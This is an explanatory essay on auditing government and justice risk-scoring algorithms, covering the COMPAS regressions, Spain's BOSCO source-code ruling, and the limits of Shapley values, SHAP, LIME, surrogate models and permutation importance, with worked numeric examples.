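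The count of two out of five depends on how the researchers divided up the hazards, and they acknowledge that others might have divided them differently. The 70-input result comes from one counterfactual method, and a method designed to change as few inputs as possible might do better. The number of inputs is a harder problem to fix, since it would complicate almost any explanation of this model.

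### Inferring COMPAS's weights from its scores

Outsiders who studied COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, had much less access. ProPublica, an American news organisation, compiled scores and criminal records for defendants in Broward County, Florida, but did not have the formula or most of the questionnaire answers used to calculate the scores.

ProPublica had both COMPAS scores and records of later arrests, so it could compare the tool's errors for Black and white defendants. According to Lighthouse Reports' summary of the 2016 investigation, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Missing labels prevented this kind of test in Rotterdam. The test neither requires nor provides any knowledge of how COMPAS weights its inputs.

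ProPublica also used a regression to estimate how the scores varied with race, age, criminal history and sex. Race had a large coefficient, and ProPublica concluded that being African-American led to a higher score even after allowing for the other factors. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, repeated the regression on slightly different data and also found a large coefficient for race, but rejected ProPublica's conclusion.

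A regression on a model's outputs finds the weights that best reproduce the scores from whatever variables the analyst has. It can assign weight to a variable the model does not receive, as it did with race in the earlier example of a re-arrest model.

This can happen when the analyst lacks an input. Suppose a secret score gives 10 points to anyone who is unemployed and nothing for any other reason, and that 60% of group A and 20% of group B are unemployed. An analyst who knows each person's group but not their employment status will find average scores of 6 and 2, and the regression will give 4 points for belonging to group A. This is a serious risk with COMPAS, whose questionnaire supplies 137 variables. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 items that feed its measures of work, education and substance abuse.

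The same error can occur even when the analyst has every input the model uses, if the analyst's regression has the wrong form for the relationship between an input and the score. Suppose another secret score gives 10 points to people under 25 and 4 points to everyone else, but the analyst assumes that each year of age changes the score by the same amount.

| Group | Age | Secret score | Regression: 13 − 0.3 × age, plus 3 for group A |
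|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 4 |

The regression reproduces every score in the data exactly, yet it gives 3 points for belonging to group A, which the real rule ignores. A straight line cannot fit the sudden drop in score at age 25, and the group input makes up the difference. The average age is 30 in both groups, so a difference in average age does not explain the error. Testing a 30-year-old in group A would expose the mistake, because the regression predicts 7 and the real score is 4.

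Rudin and colleagues found signs that COMPAS scores depend nonlinearly on age, although the documentation describes a fixed weight per year. They plotted the unrounded scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. They assumed that criminal history and the other answers can only add to the score. If so, the scores of people with the least risky answers come from age alone, and the lower edge of the plot shows how much age contributes.

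The edge bends, although it would be straight if the documentation were right. The general score falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The bend is sharper in the violence score, which falls by 0.205 a year until about age 22, roughly eight times as fast as after 48.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict what was left of each score, with and without race as an input. Race made little difference. For the general score, for example, a boosted-tree model had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

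This undermines ProPublica's inference from the regression, but it doesn't show that race and its proxies are irrelevant. Adding race reduced the error slightly in all eight comparisons the researchers report. Their models also left much of the score unexplained, and the researchers suggest that it may depend on answers to questions such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. Those answers could well differ by race. The age curves rest on about 100 people each and on assumptions that only the company could check.

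Errors in the records add to the uncertainty. Rudin and colleagues found people with long or serious criminal histories and very low scores, including a man with convictions for trafficking cocaine and battery who had the lowest possible score. They suspect that someone entered wrong answers or left some out, but without the formula they cannot rule out that COMPAS gives such people low scores even when the answers are correct. In Rotterdam, the journalists could settle such questions by changing an input and running the model again.

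### Court rulings on source code

Spain's Supreme Court has gone further than most courts in giving outsiders access to public software. Its ruling concerned BOSCO, a government program that checks whether a household qualifies for an electricity discount. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program reports whether the applicant meets the requirements but gives no reasons for a refusal.

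Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code in 2018. According to Civio (2025), the national transparency council granted access in 2019 to technical documents and test results but not to the code, which it considered protected as intellectual property. Two courts agreed, in 2021 and 2024, and added that publishing the code would endanger security. An official had warned that attackers might reach applicants' personal data or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

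The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) reversed those decisions on 11 September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio the code. The judges reasoned that BOSCO in effect decides who gets the discount, and that an automated program repeats any mistake across many applicants. They found that a description of the program was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check that its instructions match the law. They accepted that intellectual property and security can limit access, but found that neither outweighed the public interest here. On security, they noted that the government had not described the risks in enough detail, and that designers can usually foresee such risks and guard against them.

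The judgment holds that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and that competing interests must be weighed in each case. It distinguishes this access from the right under European data-protection law to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, which does not include a right to the code. Civio describes the ruling more broadly, writing that it now applies to "any, any algorithm or programme" that public bodies use and that affects citizens.

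The Spanish state also owns BOSCO, which made the intellectual-property argument weaker than it would be for a private vendor. Feathers reports that US agencies and public-records appeals bodies have ruled the most detailed information about privately built algorithms exempt from disclosure, even when the software performs a core government function.

BOSCO's source code was the right thing to request because people wrote the program's rules. A reader can compare an income limit in the code with the limit in the regulations. When a computer has learned the rules from data, the source code may contain only the procedure for learning them.

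The code shows how an office calculates the points its model gives an input, but the number of points also depends on the office's records. Suppose a program calculates the percentage of past claimants with late forms who were overpaid, subtracts the percentage for all other claimants, and stores the difference as the points for a late form. If the rates are 30% and 10%, a late form is worth 20 points. If the office runs the same program on the next year's records and both rates are 15%, a late form is worth no points.

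Rotterdam first released code without the trained model file, which the journalists needed to measure the effect of gender or language. The French benefit fund's published programs, by contrast, already include the coefficients. Anyone requesting the "source code" of a learned model therefore also needs to ask for the trained parameters, and for the version in use on the date of the decision.

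## Measuring weight with Shapley values

An auditor who can run a model can change one input at a time and record how much the score changes. When inputs act jointly, these changes do not add up to the score. Suppose a benefit office's model gives 40 points to claimants who have both a recent change of income and a new bank account, and 0 to everyone else. For a claimant with both, removing either fact lowers the score from 40 to 0, so the two facts seem to be worth 80 points in total.

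*Shapley values* divide a score into shares that do add up. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way for players to divide a payoff they earned together. In machine learning, the inputs are the players and the score is the payoff. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to models in 2010 and 2014, according to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023). Lundberg and Lee introduced the best-known version, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

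### Averaging over orders

An official who knows the model but nothing about the claimant can only guess the average score in some *reference population*, such as all current claimants. As the official learns the facts one at a time, each fact changes the guess and is credited with that change. The credit can depend on which facts came earlier, so the Shapley calculation averages it over every possible order.

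Suppose half the reference population has had a change of income, a tenth has a new account, and neither makes the other more or less likely. One person in 20 then has both, so the average score is 2. If the official learns only that the claimant's income changed, the chance of a new account is still one in ten, and the expected score rises to 4. Learning only about the new account would raise it to 20.

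| Order in which the official learns the facts | Credit to income change | Credit to new account |
|---|---|---|
| Income change, then new account | 4 − 2 = 2 | 40 − 4 = 36 |
| New account, then income change | 40 − 20 = 20 | 20 − 2 = 18 |
| Average | 11 | 27 |

The shares add up to 38, which is the gap between the claimant's 40 points and the average of 2.

In symbols, *v*(*S*) is the expected score when the official knows only the inputs in the set *S*. Here *v*(nothing) = 2, *v*(income) = 4, *v*(account) = 20 and *v*(both) = 40. With *M* inputs there are *M*! possible orders, meaning *M* × (*M* − 1) × … × 1. The Shapley value of input *i* is

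φ(*i*) = (1 / *M*!) × Σ [ *v*(*B* and *i*) − *v*(*B*) ]

where the sum runs over all the orders, and *B* is the set of inputs that come before *i* in each one. Many orders have the same *B*. Grouping them gives each set a weight of |*B*|! × (*M* − |*B*| − 1)! / *M*!, where |*B*| is the number of inputs in it. With two inputs, as in the table, every weight is one half.

### The axioms

The usual argument for this formula is that no other one has a certain list of desirable properties, or *axioms*. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the classical list for dividing up the full amount:

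- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every set of other inputs get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** an input that adds nothing to any set gets a share of zero.
- **Additivity:** if the total is the sum of two separate totals, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

The symmetry axiom allows unequal shares of 11 and 27, even though the rule treats the two facts alike, because the axiom applies to *v*, which also depends on the population. Learning only about the income change adds 2 to the expected score, while learning only about the account adds 18.

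Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) requires the axioms to hold for the model itself and describes a similar case as a failure of symmetry. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats the unequal shares as reasonable, because a value further from its average does more to make the score unusual. In the example, new accounts are rare and income changes are common, so a new account is further from the average.

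Lundberg and Lee use a different list of conditions: the shares must add up, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every set. They claim that only Shapley values meet these conditions, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that a method that always uses one fixed order also meets them. For example, if the official always learned about income first, the shares would be 2 and 36. The symmetry axiom is needed to exclude such methods. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) notes that Lundberg and Lee gave no proof of their claim.

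The mistake does not affect the formula. A more practical problem is that the axioms determine a unique answer only after someone has chosen *v*. Two analysts who choose different *v* can get different Shapley values for the same claimant.

### How the reference population changes the shares

Suppose that half the population has a new account, instead of a tenth. The average score is now 10, either fact alone raises it to 20, and each fact's share is 15. The account's share has fallen from 27 to 15 even though the model and the claimant are the same. A Shapley value therefore depends on the reference population as well as the model.

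*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that if the calculation fills in unknown facts from the whole population, each share is the average of separate comparisons, one with each person in that population. The comparisons for the original population are as follows.

| Person compared with the claimant | Share of population | Credit to income change | Credit to new account |
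|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 45% | 20 | 20 |
| Income change only | 45% | 0 | 40 |
| New account only | 5% | 40 | 0 |
| Both facts | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 11 | 27 |

The account gets more credit because many people have had an income change but no new account. They differ from the claimant only in the account, so it gets all 40 points in those comparisons.

If the office compared the claimant only with people whose income had changed, the average score would be 4, and the shares would be 0 for income and 36 for the account. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this kind of restricted comparison useful. A rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so an explanation might compare them with someone of the same age and cover only what they can change. However, age would have a share of zero even if the model penalised it heavily, so an auditor looking for age discrimination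 needs a reference population of different ages.

An input's share also depends on the reference population, so it can differ from the input's coefficient. Lundberg and Lee show that in a model that adds up weighted, independent inputs, an input's share is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average value. Suppose a late form always adds 20 points. If half the population was late, a late claimant's share for it is 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10. If only a tenth was late, the share is 18. An input's share is zero for anyone whose value is exactly average, however large the coefficient.

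For a model like the French benefit score, which converts a sum into a probability, these values are shares of the sum, not of the probability. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable AI for Trees* that there is no simple way to convert them exactly into shares of the probability.

To describe a model's overall behaviour, analysts often average the sizes of the shares and ignore their signs. In the original example, this gives 2.0 for the income change and 3.6 for the account. If the signs were kept, both averages would be zero, because the shares of people with high scores would cancel out those of people with low scores. Like Rotterdam's ranking of inputs, the averages of the sizes do not show the direction of an input's effect.

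### Filling in missing inputs

Most models cannot score an incomplete file. To find the expected score when the official knows only some of the facts, a program has to fill in the others, run the model and average the results. It can take the missing values from two groups of people:

- The *interventional* method, also called marginal, takes them from the whole reference population, whatever the official already knows.
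- The *conditional* method, also called observational, takes them only from people who match the claimant on the facts the official knows.

The two methods agree if the inputs are independent, as in the example so far, but can give very different results if the inputs are correlated.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional method. Because that method is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the inputs as independent, which in practice means using the interventional method. Much of the software has therefore differed from the definition since the start.

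The conditional method is difficult partly because few people match a claimant on many facts at once. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case in which none of the claimant's values occurs anywhere else in the data, as might happen with incomes recorded to the cent. As soon as the official learns any one fact, the claimant is the only match left. The first fact learned then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every input the same share, whatever the model does. An analyst can count near matches instead, but then has to decide how close they must be.

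Usage is still divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional method standard, while *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the interventional one as widely used. The documentation for the SHAP software lists "interventional" as one setting for tree models, alongside an automatic default and a method that uses counts stored in the trees. A reader who sees only the words "SHAP value" cannot tell which method an analyst used.

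### Why trees allow exact computation

The formula needs an expected score for every set of inputs, and *M* inputs form 2^*M* sets. For the 315 inputs of Rotterdam's welfare model, that number has 95 digits. Nobody knows a fast exact method that works for every kind of model, so most programs estimate the shares from a sample of the sets or orders. The results then vary slightly from run to run.

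An exact calculation is possible for a decision tree because the tree contains only a few tests. Suppose the office trained a tree on data from 100 people. The first test is whether a person's income changed recently, which is true for 50 of them. The second test, applied only to those 50, is whether the person has a new account. The 5 who do get 40 points, and everyone else gets none.

If the official knows only about the new account, the program cannot determine which branch to follow at the first question, so it follows both and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. Half the weight goes to the "yes" branch, where the new account leads to 40 points, and half to the "no" branch, which gives none, so the expected score is 20. If the official knows only about the income change, the program follows the "yes" branch and then splits the weight between the 5 people with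 a new account and the 45 without one, for an expected score of 4. These figures match the earlier ones, but the program calculated them from counts stored in the tree.

Repeating this for every set would still take too long. The algorithm by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues goes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of all possible sets that would reach each endpoint. It does this separately for each set size, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. For a model with many trees, the program calculates the shares in each tree and adds them, which the additivity axiom allows.

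The amount of work grows with the number of trees times the endpoints per tree times the square of the depth. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, so each tree had at most ten endpoints and nine levels. The product is at most 500 × 10 × 81 = 405,000, a small job for a computer. By contrast, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues calculated that precise sampling estimates for a kidney-disease dataset with 333 inputs would have taken almost two days of processor time.

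"Exact" here means that the program calculates the formula without sampling error, but the branch counts only approximate the conditional method. The full conditional method can give credit to an input that the trees do not use, for instance, but Kumar and colleagues note that the branch counts never can, because the trees hold no information about that input.

### An input that the model never reads

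In the late-form example, the inputs late and moves are correlated and always coincide in the records. Model A's score is 20 × late and does not depend on moves. If half the people have both, the average score is 10. A claimant with both scores 20, so Shapley values divide the 10-point difference among the inputs.

With the interventional method, learning that the form was late raises the expected score from 10 to 20. Learning about the move leaves the expected score unchanged, because the program still fills in whether the form was late from the whole population. The late form's share is therefore 10 and the move's is 0, which matches how the model works. But to calculate these shares, the program scored people who were late without moving and people who moved without being late, and the records contain no such people.

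The conditional method avoids these artificial people. Everyone who moved was also late, so learning either fact first raises the expected score from 10 to 20, and the other fact then adds nothing. Each fact gets the average of 10 and 0, which is 5, so half the credit goes to an input that the model never reads.

The difference is clearer with several models that fit the same records.

| Model | Interventional shares (late, moved) | Conditional shares (late, moved) |
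|---|---|---|
| 20 × late | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| 10 × late + 10 × moves | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 30 × late − 10 × moves | 15, −5 | 5, 5 |

The conditional shares are identical for all three models, even though the models score a claimant who was late but had not moved differently. An auditor therefore cannot use these shares to tell which model an office is using. The interventional shares differ between the models, but only because they depend on how each model scores people unlike anyone in the records.

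Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional method, using an example that differs from Model A only in scale. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To find one input's effect, an analyst should set that input and let the others vary as they normally do, without letting them shift to match. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right but their definition was wrong, so researchers who tried to make the software follow the definition more closely were making it worse.

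Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the interventional and conditional methods a "catch-22". The interventional method can depend on how a model behaves in cases the model never learned about. For example, if one input is the product of two others, the method will have the model score files in which the multiplication is wrong. The conditional method requires a separate model of how the inputs are related, which may be wrong. Its results also depend on how many inputs an analyst counts.

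Suppose the office in the first example stores the new-account field twice, under different names. With the conditional method, the Shapley value of the income change rises from 11 points to 14, and each copy of the new-account field gets 12, even though no claimant's score changes. This could matter for a model like Rotterdam's, which had around 20 inputs about language. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of an input's importance.

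SHAP's creators and other researchers replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) that the two methods answer different questions and that having both is not a flaw. The interventional method is "true to the model", so it suits a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model rejected them. The conditional method is "true to the data", so it suits a scientist who wants to know which facts carry information about an outcome and has little interest in any particular model.

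They tested the first claim on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by share, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weak evidence because the result follows almost directly from the design. The model was a logistic regression, where an input's interventional share is exactly how much the sum changes when that input moves to its average.

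For the second claim, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to pick one input from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional method found more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes that the model had ignored. But the interventional method also found more of them when they switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs, as Model B does. This second approach took seconds, while the conditional method needed six hours of preparation.

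Chen and colleagues also defend giving credit to inputs that a model doesn't use. They fitted a model of five-year mortality to data on about 25,000 people, leaving out body mass index. The conditional method still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with inputs such as waist measurement. The method could similarly show that a benefit model without an ethnicity input is relying on a proxy for ethnicity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

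*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the value to combine the two versions. The interventional method is the better starting point for an auditor who wants to know how a public body's model weights its inputs, though searching for proxies is a separate task. Chen and colleagues also favor the interventional method for most attempts to explain a model.

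### From the model to the world

An attribution can describe the model accurately and still give a false picture of what happens in people's lives. The term "interventional" makes this easy to miss because it sounds like an experiment on people. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real fact about a person from the value entered into the program, and the interventional method changes only the entered value.

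Raskutti and colleagues call an input causally irrelevant if setting it to any possible value would leave the distribution of the outcome itself unchanged. To learn whether moving house causes overpayments, a researcher would have to find out what happens to claimants when they move. Editing the "moved" field and rerunning the model shows only how the score changes. In the pneumonia example, a correct SHAP value for asthma would be negative, although asthma does not protect patients.

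Published research often uses explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME, another explanation method. Of the 150 that had used either method, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Some claimed that an input had a positive or negative effect on the outcome, while others ranked inputs by their importance to it. One concluded that its SHAP values showed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and that managers should plan their services accordingly.

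Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. Even when the true relationship was a simple weighted sum, the inputs were independent and the model predicted well, the explanations often showed the wrong direction for an effect.

One reason is that a share depends on how far the person is from the average. Suppose each month of unemployment adds 2 points to a risk score, and the average claimant has been unemployed for 10 months. Someone with 4 months gets a share of 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The minus sign means that this person has been unemployed for less time than average, but a reader might take it to mean that unemployment lowers the risk. Dividing the share by the difference from the average gives back the 2 points a month. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helps but does not solve the problem. They recommend using SHAP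 to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by other means.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested SHAP on neural networks using three artificial tasks, each with 20 inputs of which only five or six affected the outcome. SHAP gave about 16%, 41% and 50% of the credit to the irrelevant inputs. Katakam was promoting a rival method, which did better on this measure. The networks may also have picked up chance patterns in the irrelevant inputs and used them, so the result doesn't prove that SHAP misdescribed the networks. But the shares would have badly misled anyone who used them to judge which inputs affected the outcome.

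### What a SHAP value licenses one to say

For the claimant in the first example, the interventional result supports a statement like this: "The model gave this claimant 40 points, 38 more than the average for all current claimants. The method assigns 27 of those 38 points to the new bank account, averaging over the orders in which the two facts could be revealed." Several shorter statements sound similar but need other evidence.

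| Statement | Why the SHAP value does not support it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Without the new account, the score would be 27 points lower." | It would be 40 points lower. | Changing that input and running the model again |
| "The model gives the account more weight than the income change." | The rule treats them alike; new accounts are just rarer. | Reading the rule, or repeating the calculation with other reference populations |
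| "The model ignores age, because its share is zero." | Everyone in the reference population may be the same age. | Changing the age in many different files |
| "New accounts lead to overpayments." | The calculation uses the model's scores, not what happened to claimants. | A study of claimants |

A positive share also does not mean that increasing the input would raise the score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* varies around an average of 0. A person with *x* = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and the input's share is +2, but increasing *x* would lower the score.

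Even the ranking of the shares can mislead someone who wants to know which facts were enough to produce a decision. Suppose an office flags anyone who was late with a form or has moved house, and that each is true of half the population, independently. A claimant who was late but has not moved would be flagged whether or not they had moved, so not having moved is irrelevant to the result. It still gets a share of −12.5 percentage points, because people who have not moved are less likely to be flagged on average. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that in some yes-or-no models, inputs that are irrelevant in this sense can get larger shares than relevant ones.

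Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists also misunderstood what SHAP values represent, but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item reporting checklist so that readers can see the assumptions behind an attribution. For a public body's SHAP values, the essential details are the version of the model, the scale of the score, the reference population, the method of filling in missing inputs, and whether the program calculated the shares exactly or by sampling. Even with these details, the explanation covers only one person. Günther and colleagues prove that, without a limit on a decision tree's complexity, a single SHAP explanation does not narrow down how the tree may treat anyone else.

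## Local approximations and what-if tests

Shapley values divide up a person's existing score. They don't show how the score would change if one of the person's circumstances were different, which claimants and auditors often want to know. Some methods address this by replacing the model with a simpler one whose slopes are easy to read. Others change the inputs and run the model again.

### LIME, step by step

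Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works on any model that an analyst can run. To explain one claimant's score, the program does the following:

1. It makes up several thousand artificial claimants by altering the real claimant's inputs.
2. It runs the model on each of them and records the score.
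3. It gives each one a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the real claimant and σ is a width that the analyst sets. Someone at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and someone twice as far away gets 0.02.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the scores, so that the errors are smallest for the artificial claimants with the most weight.
5. It reports the coefficients of that sum, which are the slopes of a straight line, as the explanation.

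The weighted sum is a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one, in this case only near one person.

LIME can expose a bad model quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. Nobody would expect a classifier that relies on such words to work on messages from elsewhere.

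The method is less reliable when the model has sharp jumps. Suppose a benefit office's model gives 0 points to anyone unemployed for less than 12 months and 30 points to everyone else, and a claimant has been unemployed for 13 months. For simplicity, suppose also that the analyst spreads the artificial claimants evenly within *w* months of 13 and weights them equally.

The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of months and score divided by the variance of months. Here the covariance is 30(*w*² − 1)/(4*w*) and the variance is *w*²/3, so the slope is 22.5(*w*² − 1)/*w*³ for any *w* of at least 1.

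| Months either side | Slope, in points a month | Line's score at 13 months | Where the line reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | Never |
| 2 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 10.3 months |
| 6 | 3.6 | 17.5 | 8.2 months |
| 12 | 1.9 | 16.3 | 4.3 months |

None of these slopes describes the rule. A slope of 3.6 suggests that every month counts a little, although the score jumps only at 12 months. A slope of 0 is correct for small changes, but a reader could easily take it to mean that unemployment plays no part in the score, when it accounts for all 30 points. The model and the claimant are the same in every row, so the differences in slope come from the analyst's choice of width.

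Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful line if the model is highly nonlinear near the person. They suggest telling the user how well the line fits the artificial cases. But an analyst who chose by fit here would pick the flat line, which does not show the threshold. It fits its cases perfectly, while the others account for 56%, 73% and 74% of the variation in scores.

An analyst who already knew where the model's output changes abruptly could choose a sensible width, but would have little need for LIME. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to set the width, and that a reasonable choice is difficult, "if not impossible", when the shape of the model is unclear.

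Changing the width of the region used to fit a local line can even reverse the line's slope. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) drew a wavy curve of scores for a single input and fitted several lines around the same point. Some lines rose and others fell. For a hypothetical person who wanted a score of −10 or lower, one line predicted that an input of −2.5 would be enough, but the real score there was 91.5.

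### What the standard software does

The standard LIME program for tabular data fits its surrogate to ranges of values rather than the raw values. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the program's default settings and works out mathematically what it reports. The program divides each numerical input into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the data. It then creates 5,000 artificial people by picking a range at random for each input, and a value within that range. For each input, the surrogate uses only whether the artificial person is in the same range as the real one.

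People in the same ranges therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Suppose the ranges for unemployment are under 3 months, 3 to 10, 10 to 20, and over 20, with values spread evenly within each. The model's average scores are then 0, 0, 24 and 30. With only this input, LIME compares the claimant's range with the average of the other three and estimates that being unemployed for 10 to 20 months adds 24 − 10 = 14 points. It gives the same 14 points for a claimant unemployed for 11 months, whose score is 0.

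The coefficient also depends on the number of ranges. Suppose another model adds 2 points for every month, and claimants are evenly spread from 0 to 20 months. For someone at 11 months, four ranges give a coefficient of 6.7. With five ranges, the claimant falls in the middle one, whose average score equals the average across the other four, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg similarly found, in an experiment with ten inputs, that moving from four ranges to five pushed every coefficient close to zero.

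LIME's default explanation is also less local than its name suggests. Under the default width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, an artificial person who falls outside the claimant's range on every input still counts about half as much as one who matches on all of them. They nevertheless consider this default satisfactory, because very small widths shrink all the coefficients towards zero, and at some widths between those and the default a coefficient can change sign. In LIME's favour, they also prove that if the model is a weighted sum, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the true one, and that if the model ignores an input, that input's coefficient is zero except for sampling noise.

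Local methods have more trouble with an input that the model uses only for other people. Suppose a model scores unemployed claimants by months out of work and employed claimants by number of employers. LIME's artificial versions of an unemployed claimant include some with jobs, so it may give weight to the number of employers, which had no effect on this person's score. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show that both LIME and Shapley values have this problem, even when the inputs are independent and the calculation is exact. They propose an alternative that first groups people for whom the same inputs matter.

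### Imitating the whole model

An analyst can also fit a single *global surrogate* to the model's outputs for everyone. This might be a short decision tree that reproduces most of a neural network's decisions. Analysts usually report how often the two models agree, but agreement does not show that both models use the same inputs.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 claimants, and its only criterion is a new bank account. Of those 100 people, 90 have also just moved house, as have 20 people without a new account. A surrogate that flags everyone who has moved matches the model on 90 flagged claimants and 880 others, or 97% of all claimants. But moving house is not the reason the model flagged any of those 90 people. The 97% is also less impressive than it looks, because a surrogate that flagged nobody would match the model on 90% of claimants.

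The analyst could expose the error with a what-if test by changing the record of a flagged claimant who has moved to show no move, then running the model again. The flag would remain. Analysts who have only past scores, like the outsiders who fitted regressions to COMPAS scores, can't run this test.

A surrogate that matched the model on every possible file, including artificial ones, would give the right answer to any what-if question, even if its internal steps differed from the model's.

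### Shuffling one input

*Permutation importance* measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. The analyst shuffles that input's values among the people in the data, leaves everything else in place, and runs the model again:

importance of input *j* = average error after shuffling *j* − average error before

The calculation requires the true outcomes, which the journalists in Rotterdam never received. Without them, an analyst can measure how far the scores move, but not how much less accurate they become. Neither measurement shows whether the input raises or lowers scores.

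Shuffling can produce records of people who could not exist, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*). One remedy is to restrict the shuffle to people who are alike in other respects, but this changes what the method measures.

The models of late forms and house moves are an example. In the records, half the people have both a late form and a house move, and half have neither. Suppose the true outcome is 20 for people with both and 0 for the rest, so that all three models below predict perfectly. The table gives the rise in average squared error.

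| Model | Shuffle late forms | Shuffle moves | Shuffle either input among people who match on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × late | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 × late + 10 × moves | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 30 × late − 10 × moves | 450 | 50 | 0 |

The unrestricted results follow a formula that Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) prove in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. For a linear regression, the expected rise in mean squared error is twice the squared coefficient times the input's variance. Each input here has a variance of 0.25, so a coefficient of 20 gives 2 × 400 × 0.25 = 200. The restricted results are all zero because everyone who moved was also late, and swapping values among them changes nothing.

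Researchers interpret this gap in opposite ways. *TRIP* (2025) reports simulations in which correlated inputs scored much higher with unrestricted shuffling, and treats the difference as inflation. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that restricted shuffling can substantially understate the importance of correlated inputs, and that it estimates the same quantity as removing the input and retraining the model. Restricted shuffling measures what an input adds to the information in the others, while unrestricted shuffling measures how the existing model's output changes with the value of that input.

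Unrestricted shuffling better reflects how a model weights its inputs, but it can be badly misleading with more complicated models. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with products of pairs of inputs to 506 records of Boston house prices. Shuffling the input for land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, although guessing the average price for every house would have produced an error of only 84. Two kinds of restricted shuffle raised the error by 0.72 and 54, so the effect of restricting the shuffle also depends heavily on the method.

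SHAP values for the same regression had a similar problem. One house had a predicted price of $6,000, yet its property-tax input received a share of $448,000. To calculate that share, the program ran the model on combinations of inputs that no real house would have, and the model predicted prices as low as minus $1 million for them. The effect was small for a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree predicts an average of prices from its training data, so it cannot produce such extreme values.

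### Drawing the curve

An analyst can see the effect of one input more directly by varying it over its whole range for one person and plotting the scores as an *individual conditional expectation curve*, or individual curve. For the claimant at 13 months, the curve is flat at 0 until 12 months, where it jumps to 30 and stays there. It reveals the rule that none of the LIME slopes showed, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a width, although plotting points too far apart would make the position of the jump less precise.

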